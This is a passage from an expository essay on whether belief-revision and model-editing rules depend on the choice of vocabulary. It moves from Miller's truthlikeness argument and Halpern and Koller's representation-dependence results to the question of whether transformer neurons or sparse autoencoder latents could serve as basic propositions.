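Chandler and Booth prove that all three have a property they call Representation Invariance: if we reshuffle the ranking and the new information together, the outcome is reshuffled in the same way. Haldimann and Beierle prove a matching result for natural and lexicographic revision and show that Dalal's rule fails the same test.

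The swap argument does not apply to these rules. If the ranking makes "Ana in Rome, Ben in Paris" more plausible than "both in Rome", swapping these two worlds changes the ranking. The ranking is part of the rule's input, so the input changes too, and the rule can keep Ben in Paris.

But a ranking that favours Ben's staying already contains the answer to the question about Ben. If someone produced it by counting changes in basic propositions, it still depends on the vocabulary. If it came from experience of how people move house, it adds real information that the list of beliefs left out. A rule that ignores the vocabulary therefore has to give up the unrelated beliefs unless it is given a ranking in addition to the old beliefs and the edit.

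### Respecting only some translations

One could also require invariance under only some translations. Marquis and Schwind define language independence in terms of *symbol translations*, which replace each basic proposition with a formula and leave "and", "or" and "not" in place. They argue for considering restricted types of translation, identify several families of them, and work out how hard it is for a computer to tell whether a translation belongs to a given family.

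Chandler and Booth describe one of Marquis and Schwind's conditions, Belief Amount Preservation, which requires any sentence true in exactly one world to translate into a sentence also true in exactly one world. When the two vocabularies are the same size, the translations that meet this condition are the permutations of the worlds. Replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" violates the condition because a complete description in the old vocabulary leaves the exact colour open.

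AGM rules can fail under much milder translations than these. Schwind and Inoue point out that every rule based on a distance between worlds satisfies the AGM postulates, including rules that give a symbol its own weight. Swapping the weights of "Ben lives in Paris" and "they live in the same city" was enough to move Ben. If a rule attaches the weights to the letters p and q, whatever they stand for, swapping the letters has the same effect.

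The following table compares the rules that take only beliefs and new information as input:

| Rule | Exchanging the names of two basic propositions | Replacing a basic proposition by its negation | Any permutation of the worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance with unequal weights fixed to symbols | can change the result | no effect | can change the result |
| Dalal, Satoh | no effect | no effect | can change the result |
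| Full-meet revision | no effect | no effect | no effect |

Marquis and Schwind study both revision and merging, which combines the beliefs of several sources, and the longer 2014 version of their study adds update. As with revision, some merging and update rules satisfy the standard postulates but lack the most basic form of language independence. Requiring some invariance therefore excludes some rules that the postulates allow. Dalal's rule meets a modest requirement of this kind without losing unrelated beliefs, but that requirement is too weak to determine whether Ben moves.

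### The same cost in probabilistic reasoning

Halpern and Koller show in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that a very similar choice arises in probabilistic reasoning, so a language model does not avoid it by giving probabilities instead of yes-or-no beliefs.

They consider procedures that start from a set of statements about probabilities and draw conclusions about other probabilities. Many different probability distributions usually fit the statements. Plain logical entailment accepts a conclusion only if it holds in all of them. A bolder procedure picks out some of the distributions and accepts whatever holds in those. The best-known example is maximum entropy, which picks the distribution with the largest value of

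H(μ) = −Σ μ(x) log μ(x)

where the sum runs over all worlds x. This is the most evenly spread distribution that fits the statements.

Suppose we know nothing about an object and ask how likely it is to be colourful. If "colourful" is the only basic proposition, there are two worlds, and maximum entropy gives the answer 1/2. If the basic propositions are "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, there are eight worlds. The object is colourful in seven of them, so the answer is 7/8.

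In Halpern and Koller's second example, we know that half of all birds fly. With the basic propositions "bird" and "flies", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird", it gives 2/3, because only three worlds are possible and the thing is a bird in two of them.

They define when two descriptions are equivalent using what they call a *faithful embedding*, which matches every statement in one description with a statement in the other. The matching respects "or" and "not", and one statement implies another exactly when their counterparts do. Two separate propositions p and q therefore can't both be matched with the same proposition r, because that would add the information that p and q always agree. Unlike a permutation, a faithful embedding can lead to a more detailed description, as the step from "colourful" to the three colours does.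 A procedure is *representation independent* if no faithful embedding changes its conclusions.

Their Theorem 4.11 concerns purely factual premises, each of which gives some statement probability 1. From these, a representation-independent procedure yields essentially nothing beyond what logic entails. It gives probability 1 to statements that follow from the premises and probability 0 to statements they rule out. For any other statement, it can establish only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. So if the only premise is that Ana lives in Rome, no such procedure can determine how likely Ben is to live in Paris.

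To see how the proof works, suppose that without any information a procedure gives "colourful" a probability α, strictly between 0 and 1. We could also match "colourful" with "red" alone, so "red" must have probability α, and "blue" and "green" must each have it too. If an object can have only one colour, the probability that it has one of the three is then 3α. But the original matching requires this probability to be α, and 3α equals α only if α is 0. Halpern and Koller add that these matchings are all very natural, so a better definition of equivalence would be unlikely to exclude them.

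The theorem does not cover premises that give intermediate probabilities. For such premises, Halpern and Koller construct a representation-independent procedure that goes beyond entailment. It infers that something has a probability of at least 1/3 from the premise that its probability is at least 1/4. They offer it as a technical counterexample, and nobody would want to reason that way.

Theorem 4.16 is more relevant to editing. People normally assume that two claims with no known connection are independent, so the probability that both are true is the product of their separate probabilities. Halpern and Koller prove that a representation-independent procedure cannot make even a minimal version of this assumption. A procedure that updates on new facts by conditioning, the standard method, therefore cannot both be representation independent and ignore irrelevant information.

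The case of Ana and Ben shows why independence is so sensitive to the vocabulary. Suppose each of them lives in Paris with probability 0.9 and otherwise in Rome, independently of the other. They both live in Paris with probability 0.81 and both in Rome with probability 0.01, so they share a city with probability 0.82. "Ana lives in Paris" and "they live in the same city" are both true exactly when Ana and Ben both live in Paris, which has probability 0.81. If the two statements were independent, that probability would be 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738. Someone who assumes that the addresses are independent therefore has to deny that Ana's address is independent of whether they share a city.

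### Whether the choice of language carries information

Halpern and Koller think these results support the view that representation dependence is justified. On this view, a person who chooses a vocabulary expresses something about the world, and a procedure that uses the vocabulary uses that information. They compare representation dependence to bias in machine learning, where researchers have long accepted that no system can generalize from examples without favoring some generalizations in advance.

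Halpern and Koller also give a reason to doubt this view. In their example, one agent has a temperature sensor and a motion sensor, and another has a colour sensor and a distance sensor. It seems reasonable for the agents to divide up the world differently. But if their vocabularies carry information, they may reach different conclusions about how far away a certain tree is before either has observed anything, even though both can express that distance. If they then swapped sensors, they would have to swap conclusions too, still without having observed anything. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable.

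Two editors who test the same language model with different lists of facts are in much the same position. They may agree about the edit and about every answer the model gives, and still disagree about whether Ben should move. If one of them knows that Ana and Ben are married, she has a good reason to treat "they live in the same city" as basic, and her choice carries information. She could also state that information openly, as a further belief or a ranking of the worlds. If she took her list from a convenient database, it may reflect only how somebody arranged the columns. Nobody can tell from the vocabulary alone which of these is the case. The claim that language carries information can therefore explain why a good choice works, but it does not show that any particular choice is good.

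### Which translations to respect

The case for full-meet revision depends on treating every translation equally, but there is little reason to use most of them. In the example of the three friends, one permutation swaps only the two worlds in which Ana and Ben both live in Rome. It replaces "Cleo lives in Paris" with "Cleo lives in Paris, unless Ana and Ben both live in Rome, in which case she lives in Rome too". This can logically serve as a basic proposition, but it is hard to think of anyone who would start from it.

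Trying to satisfy all vocabularies at once can lead to contradiction. Haldimann and Beierle propose a generalization of Parikh's axiom, which protects beliefs that form a separate group from the new information. Their version also protects groups that become separate only after translation into another vocabulary. The original axiom keeps Ben in Paris under one vocabulary and in Ana's city under another. The generalized axiom requires both, so no consistent set of beliefs can satisfy it when Ana is in Rome.

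Excluding contrived vocabularies, though, would not solve the whole problem. A single swap made the question about Ben undecidable, and "they live in the same city" is an ordinary thing to say.

The contrived vocabularies do explain why the damage spreads so far. Suppose the model also believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. To make a rule give up this belief when Ana moves, we need a translation that links the two subjects, such as replacing "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*" with "Ana lives in Paris if and only if Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*". Both statements are true before the edit, so the old beliefs and the edit are written the same way in either vocabulary. A rule that respects this translation must treat alike the worlds in which Shakespeare wrote the play and those in which he did not.

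If we reject this translation but accept any that only rearranges Ana's and Ben's addresses, the result is much less drastic. After the edit, a rule can keep the two worlds in which Ana lives in Rome and Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, one with Ben in Paris and one with him in Rome. The accepted translations may swap these two worlds, but they never swap either with a world in which somebody else wrote the play. The edit therefore leaves Ben's address open but preserves the model's belief that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*.

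Halpern and Koller recommend a compromise of this kind. They would accept refining "colourful" into "red, blue or green", or defining a flying bird as a bird that flies, but they see no reason to demand the same conclusions after someone turns "red" into "sparrow". They construct procedures that are invariant under a chosen class of translations, using relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Anyone using such a procedure has to choose the class, and needs a reason to admit "they live in the same city" as a starting point while excluding the statement that ties Ana's address to the authorship of *Hamlet*.

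## Arguments that some vocabularies are better than others

Anyone who accepts "they live in the same city" as a basic proposition but rejects a contrived one needs a reason for the difference. Philosophers of science began looking for such reasons about a decade before the AGM theory appeared, while studying *truthlikeness*, the closeness of a theory to the whole truth. In 1974 David Miller showed that the number of errors in a theory can depend on the vocabulary we use to count them, and several replies to Miller are arguments that one vocabulary is better than another.

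### Miller's weather example

Karl Popper believed that science makes progress towards the truth even though its theories are probably all false. That is possible only if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates this with the number of planets, which is eight. Someone who thinks there are nine is wrong, but much less wrong than someone who thinks there are nine billion.

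In 1963 Popper proposed that a theory gets closer to the truth when it gains true consequences without gaining false ones, or loses false ones without losing true ones. Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other false theory. Suppose we add a truth t to a theory that already implies some falsehood f. The new theory also implies the falsehood "f and t", which the old theory did not imply. For a similar reason, we cannot remove a falsehood from a false theory without losing some truths, unless we remove all the falsehoods.

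Tichý suggested counting only a theory's errors about a few basic conditions, which gives its Hamming distance from the truth. In his example, the weather is either hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If it is hot, rainy and windy, the theory that it is cold, rainy and windy has one error, and the theory that it is cold, dry and still has three.

Miller replied with two new words. The weather is *minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy, and *arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. On a hot day "minnesotan" amounts to "rainy" and "arizonan" to "windy", while on a cold day they amount to "dry" and "still". Together with "hot", they distinguish the same eight kinds of weather. Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, lists the errors in each theory when the weather is hot, rainy and windy:

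| Theory | Errors | The same theory in Miller's vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| hot, rainy, still | 1 | hot, minnesotan, not arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, windy | 1 | hot, not minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |
| hot, dry, still | 2 | hot, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
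| cold, rainy, still | 2 | cold, not minnesotan, arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Six theories have the same number of errors in both vocabularies. Of the other two, "cold, rainy, windy" goes from one error to three, and "cold, dry, still" goes from three to one.

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either vocabulary, because each can be defined from the other. Miller built the new words out of the old ones, but the weather is also rainy exactly when "hot" and "minnesotan" are both true or both false of it, and windy exactly when the same holds for "hot" and "arizonan". If we object that "minnesotan" is less basic because it is defined using "rainy", someone who grew up with Miller's vocabulary could make the same objection to "rainy".

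Miller concluded that Tichý's measure fails, because closeness to the truth, like truth itself, should not depend on language. In 1975 he extended the argument to numerical predictions, and Branden Fitelson later applied it to degrees of belief.

The example also works as a case of belief revision. Suppose we believe that it is hot, rainy and windy, and then learn that it is cold. The last four rows of the table now give the distances from our old beliefs. Dalal's rule keeps our beliefs about the rain and the wind if we use Tichý's vocabulary, but replaces them with the belief that the weather is dry and still if we use Miller's. "Minnesotan" has the same logical form as "Ana and Ben live in the same city", the sentence that reversed the result for Ben.

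### Natural properties

Most people will feel that rain is a real feature of the weather and that "minnesotan" is a trick with words. David Armstrong's work offers a basis for this feeling. He held that only some predicates correspond to genuine properties, and that science has to find out which. Our best guess would be the basic terms of fundamental physics, perhaps "electron" and "mass". David Lewis held a related view, on which properties can be more or less natural. The weather example needs these degrees because "rainy" isn't a basic term of physics either. It may still be more natural than "minnesotan" if physicists can define it more simply.

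However, we may not know which properties are the natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who knows only that it is rainy and compares the theory "cold, rainy, windy" with the theory "cold, dry, windy". If heat, rain and wind are the right things to count, the theory with rain must have one error fewer, because the two theories differ only about rain. This doesn't follow if Miller's conditions are the right ones. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, then counting by Miller's conditions, the theory with rain has three errors and the other has two.

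The encyclopedia also suggests a way out. We might have evidence about which properties are genuine, for instance from whether they enter into causal relations. We could then give each candidate vocabulary a probability and average the distances. For someone who believed in hot, rainy and windy weather and learns that it is cold, let p be the probability that Tichý's vocabulary is the natural one and 1 − p the probability that Miller's is. The expected distances are:

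- cold, rainy, windy: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p
- cold, dry, still: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + 2p
- each of the other two kinds of cold weather: 2

If p is even slightly above one half, the smallest expected change keeps both the rain and the wind. If p is exactly one half, all four distances equal 2, and we have to give up both beliefs, as under full-meet revision. So a theory of natural properties could support Dalal's rule even if we weren't certain about the vocabulary, but a tiny difference in the evidence could change which beliefs we keep.

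Even a complete list of natural properties would not be enough to tell someone how to revise her beliefs. In a place where it rains only in hot weather, a person who learns that it is cold should stop believing that it is raining, however natural a property rain is. She needs to know which conditions tend to occur together, and two equally natural conditions may be closely connected or unrelated.

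### Whether the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities

Tichý himself replied that Miller's supposed translations are not translations, because "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" express different propositions. On his view, one theory can therefore be close to the truth and its supposed translation far from it without contradiction.

The argument, which Graham Oddie developed further, starts from the idea that a set of possibilities has a geometry. The eight combinations of heat, rain and wind form the corners of a cube. Two corners are neighbours if they differ in exactly one condition, so "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours. In the cube for Miller's vocabulary, their supposed translations are "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", which are at opposite corners. Two possibilities can't both be neighbours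 and not be neighbours, so if the geometry is part of what makes each possibility the one it is, at least one of the translations must be wrong.

Kit Fine has endorsed a reply of this kind within a theory of truthmakers, the states that make statements true. If heat, rain and wind are the basic states, rain alone makes "it is rainy" true, whereas "it is minnesotan" requires either heat and rain or cold and dryness. This structural difference is real, but it depends on which states we take as basic. If we started with Miller's conditions instead, "rainy" would have the more complicated truthmakers.

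Tichý and Oddie also accuse Miller of using "minnesotan" in two incompatible ways. Raclavský sets out this charge in detail in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller's Argument*. If "minnesotan" abbreviates "hot if and only if rainy", we should replace it with its definition before we count errors, and the ranking of theories never changes. If it is a basic term with no definition connecting it to rain, we have no grounds for translating a theory about rain into a theory about minnesotan weather. According to Raclavský, Miller's argument uses the first reading to translate the theories and the second to count their errors.

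The charge seems to overlook the possibility that two peoples each learn their weather words from experience, without hearing the other's, and discover only later that days are minnesotan exactly when they are either both hot and rainy or neither. The connection would then be a discovery about the weather, and both peoples could still count errors in their own basic terms. In this case, Tichý's supporters can avoid the reversal only by claiming that the two peoples describe different possibilities.

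That claim is hard to believe about the weather. In an earlier paper, *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller's Translation Invariance Demand)*, Raclavský concedes that the same things happen in the air however we describe a day, but answers that a possible world is a way of conceiving what happens and so belongs to a system of concepts. Closeness to the truth then depends on the system of concepts as well as on the theory and the truth. Raclavský compares this with measuring a length, since nobody expects the number to stay the same when we change from metres to yards. But changing from Tichý's vocabulary to Miller's reverses which of two theories is nearer the truth, whereas a change of units never reverses which of two objects is nearer. Miloš Taliga, in *Why Verisimilitude Should Not Be Dependent on Conceptual Systems* (2008), allows that such dependence may be natural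 but calls it "hardly acceptable".

Rival theories also become difficult to compare if different basic terms create different possibilities. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as its basic quantities, or with mass and momentum, and they normally regard the two versions as equivalent. They may be wrong to do so if the possibilities depend on the basic terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two imaginary groups of researchers who observe the same weather. One conjectures "cold, rainy, windy" and the other "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan". If it is in fact hot, rainy and windy, the first group is close to the truth and the second is as far from it as possible, although they made what looks like the same mistake.

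Oddie thinks that Miller's argument must be wrong somewhere because the same reasoning would discredit the notions of accuracy, confirmation, sameness of state and change. Miller had already accepted this result for accuracy. The size of a change does vary with the vocabulary when we measure it by counting, but that need not make the notion of change useless. It may only mean that a statement about the size of a change is incomplete until someone says what to count.

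Miller defended the argument again in his 2006 review, *Thirty Years of Language Dependence*. He complained that it had "signally failed" to make language-dependent definitions less popular, and said that some writers' first reaction was to flee from it. He also objected that Tichý's account does not explain what to do when scientists rewrite a theory with new basic terms. Raclavský replied that we should translate the new terms back. If somebody introduces "floridian" for weather that is rainy if and only if it is windy, we restate every claim about floridian weather in terms of rain and wind, and then count. That works as long as everyone agrees on which terms came first, but Miller's example was meant to remove that agreement. In *Not Much Has Changed. A Rejoinder to Raclavský* (2008), Miller concluded that Raclavský's first paper did little to advance the discussion.

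If Tichý is right, there is little reason to demand vocabulary independence, because statements with different basic terms cannot be translated into each other. Dalal's rule would be correct in each vocabulary separately. But suppose two people at the same window learn that it is cold outside and revise their beliefs in different vocabularies. One now expects rain and the other expects a dry day. They disagree about whether to take an umbrella, even if their beliefs cannot be translated into each other's vocabulary.

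### Convex regions

In 2000, Peter Gärdenfors, one of the three founders of AGM, offered a more specific test for natural properties. He places things in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as temperature or brightness, and proposes that a natural property occupies a convex region of that space, meaning that everything between two members of the region also belongs to it.

Suppose that a day is hot above 20 degrees, rainy above 5 millimetres of rain, and "minnesotan" if it is either both hot and rainy or neither. A day with 30 degrees and 20 millimetres is minnesotan, and so is a day with 5 degrees and no rain. The day halfway between them, with 17.5 degrees and 10 millimetres, is rainy but not hot, so it is not minnesotan, and the term fails the test. "Rainy" passes because any day between two rainy days also has more than 5 millimetres of rain.

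Convexity also matters for learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a measure that averages the distance from the truth over all the worlds a person has not ruled out. By this measure, someone whose beliefs are true always gets closer to the whole truth when they learn a further truth that occupies a convex region. If it is hot, rainy and windy, a person who knows nothing about the weather has an average distance of 1.5. Learning that it is rainy reduces this to 1, while learning that it is minnesotan leaves it at 1.5.

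But all of this depends on which space is used. With Miller's vocabulary, the numbers are reversed, and learning that it is rainy brings no progress. In the cube for either vocabulary, the convex regions correspond to its basic conditions, their negations and combinations of these. The problem remains with numerical scales. Eyre measures heat and rain by how far they are above or below average and represents "minnesotan" by the product of the two numbers, which is positive when both are high or both are low. If we plot days by their heat and this product, the minnesotan days fill half of the plane, which is convex, while the rainy days fill two opposite quarters, which together form a region that isn't convex.

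Gärdenfors therefore appeals to logic, linguistics and experiments for evidence that favors one space over another. Such evidence may well show that people perceive temperature and rainfall as separate dimensions. A rule of minimal change could then use distances in that space instead of counting propositions. A drop from 21 degrees to 19 would be a small change and a drop to minus 10 a large one, although both change "hot" from true to false. But the rule would reflect how similar two situations seem to people, which may be a poor guide to what else has changed when one belief turns out to be wrong.

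### The inquirer's interests

Ilkka Niiniluoto accepts that degrees of truthlikeness depend on the system of concepts used, and regards the choice of system as practical. On this view, we count errors about heat, rain and wind because those are what we want to know about.

Unfamiliar words sometimes suit a person's interests better than familiar ones. A gardener's seedlings might dry out on hot days without rain and rot on cold days with it. For her, the most important fact about the weather is whether it is minnesotan, meaning either hot and rainy or cold and dry. A forecast that gets this right is good for her even if it is wrong about both heat and rain.

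In *Thirty Years of Language Dependence*, Miller describes the appeal to practical interests as an attempt to disable the charge of relativism for good. He worries that if two people with different interests rank the same theories in opposite ways, neither ranking seems to be a fact about how close the theories are to the truth. Taliga later made the same point in *O jazykovej závislosti niektorých ocenení pravdeblízkosti*, arguing that the ranking cannot depend on the language when the situation is the same. One could answer that each person is right about a different question, just as a farmer and a sailor can reasonably rate the same forecaster differently, and for some purposes this seems enough.

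In belief revision, however, letting interests determine the basic propositions can lead to wishful thinking. Suppose the gardener believes that it is hot and rainy, and then learns that it is cold. If her interests make "minnesotan" (hot and rainy, or cold and dry) a basic proposition, the smallest change keeps it, so she concludes that it is dry and her seedlings are safe. Her interests can determine which mistakes would harm her most, and so which beliefs she should check first, but they are not evidence about whether it is raining.

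### Quantities that survive translation

In a 1991 paper in *Synthese*, Eric Barnes agreed with Miller that the number of true basic statements in a false theory depends on the language, but argued that, under certain assumptions, the number of *known* statements does not. Scientific progress would then consist in gaining knowledge, and it could be objective without a measure of truthlikeness.

In *The Problem of Verisimilitude and Counting Partially Identical Properties*, Britton (2004) objects that Barnes cannot avoid metaphysics in this way. She thinks any solution has to distinguish basic properties from composite ones, which brings back the question of which properties are basic.

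Still, the appeal to knowledge suggests that a rule for belief revision could usefully take a person's evidence into account. If she has seen the rain through her window and only guessed at the temperature, learning that it is cold gives her no reason to doubt the rain, whichever words she uses for the weather. The rule could keep her belief in the rain for that reason. Like the rules that start from a ranking of worlds, it would need more information than her beliefs and the new fact.

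Eyre proposes another quantity that survives translation. Scientists never know a measurement exactly, so they judge a difference between prediction and observation by comparing it with the size of error they expect. If δ lists the differences for several quantities, the total misfit is

δᵀ C⁻¹ δ

where C is the covariance matrix, which records how large the errors in each quantity tend to be and how far errors in different quantities go together. Eyre gives hot, rainy and windy the value 1 and their opposites the value −1, and assumes that errors in the three are equally large and independent. Errors about "minnesotan" and "arizonan" are then not independent, because a mistake about heat affects both. The theory "cold, rainy, windy" contains three errors in Miller's vocabulary, but all three come from one mistake about the temperature, and the formula corrects for this. With errors of unit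 size, this theory has a misfit of 4 in both vocabularies, and "cold, dry, still" has a misfit of 12 in both. Eyre's method for translating the covariances is exact only for very small errors in general, but it gives matching results for all eight kinds of weather here.

The ranking still depends on an assumption about the covariance matrix. Eyre acknowledges that the ranking would reverse if errors about heat, "minnesotan" and "arizonan" were independent. But this assumption is better than a choice of words, because observations can count for or against it.

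The same formula can serve as a measure of change, if C describes how the conditions themselves vary together. Let ρ be the correlation between heat and rain, and suppose that wind is independent of both. For someone who believed it was hot and rainy and learns that it is cold, the two options cost:

- change only the heat: 4 / (1 − ρ²)
- change both heat and rain: 8 / (1 + ρ)

With no correlation, giving up only her belief in the heat is a change of size 4, and giving up the rain as well is a change of size 8, so she should keep believing in the rain. The two changes are the same size at ρ = 1/2. Above that, giving up both beliefs is the smaller change, which is sensible in a place where it rains mainly in hot weather.

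Meteorologists can estimate such a correlation from records of many days. It is less clear which records to use for a single fact about particular people. Estimating the correlation between Ana's address and Ben's, for example, requires deciding whether to look at pairs of strangers, colleagues or spouses.

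## Whether a neural network supplies its own basic propositions

Philosophers have looked for a privileged vocabulary in physics, in perception and in people's interests. With a language model there is one more place to look, the network itself. If a network stored its facts as separate items, an editor could count how many of them an edit changes, and nobody would have to choose a vocabulary. To serve as basic propositions, the items would have to meet three conditions:

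- *Truth*: each item stands for a statement that is true or false of the world.
- *Independence*: each item can change while the others stay fixed.
- *Uniqueness*: the network determines a single set of items, apart from their names.

Ana's and Ben's addresses meet the conditions of truth and independence but not uniqueness, because "they live in the same city" can replace either address.

### Networks with yes-or-no inputs

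Networks that take yes-or-no inputs are the easiest to examine, because each input can stand for one proposition. *Editing Boolean Classifiers* (Schwind, Inoue and Marquis, 2023) studies programs that turn a list of such inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Researchers can convert many trained models, including random forests and binary neural networks, into logical formulas that give the same answers.

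In their example, a bank's program approves a loan for anyone who has a high income, owns her home and has no debts. It also receives a fourth input, whether the applicant has repaid an earlier loan, but ignores it. An experienced employee knows that the program wrongly refuses two kinds of applicant. Bob has a low income and doesn't own his home, but he has no debts and has repaid a loan. Cindy has a low income and debts, but she owns her home and has repaid a loan.

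The four inputs allow sixteen profiles, of which the program approves two. Schwind and colleagues propose postulates for editing it, modelled on those of AGM. Among other things, the edited program must approve the new examples, and it must stay as it was if it approved them already. Very different rules satisfy the postulates:

| Rule | Whom the edited program approves | Profiles approved |
|---|---|---|
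| Add only the new examples | the two old profiles, Bob's and Cindy's | 4 |
| Widen by Hamming distance | anyone with a high income, a home or no debts | 14 |
| Fill in between old and new | anyone who has repaid a loan and has a home or no debts | 6 |

The widening rule works like Dalal's search. It approves every profile within a certain number of flips of an approved one, using the smallest number that includes the new examples. Bob and Cindy are each two flips away, so that number is two. The filling-in rule pairs each new example with the nearest approved profile and approves every applicant who has the features those two share. As a result, it now refuses an applicant with a high income, a home and no debts who has never repaid a loan.

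A "world" here is one possible applicant profile. In the case of Ana and Ben, exactly one of the four worlds is actual, but a lender may approve many profiles at once. Schwind and colleagues therefore could not use the AGM postulates unchanged. When new information is compatible with old beliefs, an AGM rule keeps only the worlds that fit both. A lender who followed this rule would start refusing good customers who were not among the latest examples.

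The inputs meet the condition of truth, and each can vary while the others stay fixed, but the bank chose them. Instead of asking about debts directly, it could have asked whether an applicant's debts "match" her income, meaning that she has either a high income and no debts or a low income and debts. Her answer and her income would together still reveal whether she has debts, so the form would distinguish the same sixteen profiles. But Bob would be three flips from the nearest approved profile, and the widening rule would approve everybody, including people with a low income, no home and debts, whom it refused before.

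Of the three rules in the table, only the one that adds nothing but the new examples gives the same result with both forms. It changes as few of the program's sixteen answers as possible, and the number of changed answers doesn't depend on how the form describes the applicants. However, the program's answers stay the same for anyone who differs even slightly from Bob and Cindy. In 2021 Coste-Marquis and Marquis required corrections to classifiers to follow this rule, and Schwind and colleagues object that it leaves no room for generalization. Like full-meet revision, the rule becomes independent of the vocabulary by losing most of its usefulness.

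*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes training such networks as a series of belief changes. Each input becomes a proposition, and the network's beliefs are the formula that is true for exactly the combinations of inputs that make it output yes. One small network was trained to output yes when at least two of its three inputs were 1. It first output yes for all eight combinations, then for seven, then for six, and finally for the correct four.

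In earlier work, Aravanis modelled each step of training with full-meet revision and full-meet contraction, which withdraws a belief. In the newer paper, Aravanis replaces them with lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction, because full-meet revision discards all earlier beliefs when new information contradicts them, and it violates Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. Aravanis proves that the replacements can reproduce the whole course of training, provided that no new disagreements arise along the way between the network's current answers and its later ones. Dalal's rule has a smaller role. Aravanis recommends it only in suitable cases, for arranging intermediate stages between an old and a new set of beliefs.

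The theorem does not single out the inputs as basic. Lexicographic revision and the condition about disagreements both respect every translation, because they concern sets of worlds. The same proof would work with any other propositions that distinguish the same worlds. The proof also constructs the "new information" for each step from the network's answers before and after that step, so it can only describe steps that have already happened.

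A language model's inputs would be poor candidates for basic propositions because they are tokens. "The fifth token is *Paris*" describes the prompt, not where someone lives. If the network has basic propositions, they must be further inside it.

### Coordinates and neurons

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. One might hope that each number, or coordinate, stands for something specific.

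Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why the design of the network gives no reason to expect this. A layer reads the stream h by multiplying it by a matrix W. If R is a rotation and Rᵀ the opposite rotation, then

W h = (W Rᵀ)(R h)

so we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrix, and the layer receives the same numbers as before. If we also rotate everything the layers write, the whole network gives the same answers. Elhage and colleagues tried this on a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing a normalization step that treats the coordinates slightly unequally. The rotation changed the model's prediction error far less than training it again from a different random start would have done.

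A rotation can mix all 1,280 coordinates of that model's stream. If one coordinate stood for "Ben lives in Paris" before the rotation, none would afterwards, but the model would still give the same answers about Ben. So the coordinates fail the uniqueness condition.

Trained models still favour some axes. In a typical layer of the model, between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values, which should not happen if training treated all directions alike. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalization step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding errors. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the adjustment of each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the extreme values in a model with 12 million parameters and found that they disappeared when a simpler algorithm replaced Adam.

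These axes are therefore a poor guide to what the network represents. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model in which every layer used its own random rotation. Its residual stream had no favoured axes, and it performed as well as the original.

Neurons are a more promising candidate. Between reading the stream and writing to it, many layers compute a set of numbers, called neurons, and apply a simple function to each one separately. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation changes the result, so the neuron axes matter to the computation.

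Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that reordering the neurons leaves the network's function unchanged, as does rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and undoing this at its output. Within one network, then, the neurons are nearly unique apart from their names. But they fail the condition of truth, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so we can't count the beliefs an edit changes by counting the neurons it changes.

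### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts that neurons mix together. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network trained on the internal states of a language model. It converts each state x into a long list f in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then tries to rebuild the state from the list:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

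The function σ sets most of the entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for non-zero entries)

The entries of f are called *latents* or features. Each has a direction in the model's internal space, and the rebuilt state is a sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant. Researchers find out what a latent stands for by reading the passages in which it is active. One may respond to Albert Einstein, another to percent signs.

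Latents are much easier to interpret than neurons, but they still don't quite meet the condition of truth. A latent that responds to Einstein marks a topic, and it can be active on both true and false sentences about him.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of units, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

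Completeness can be tested by inserting latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. In one experiment, some of the inserted latents made the rebuilt states more accurate, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

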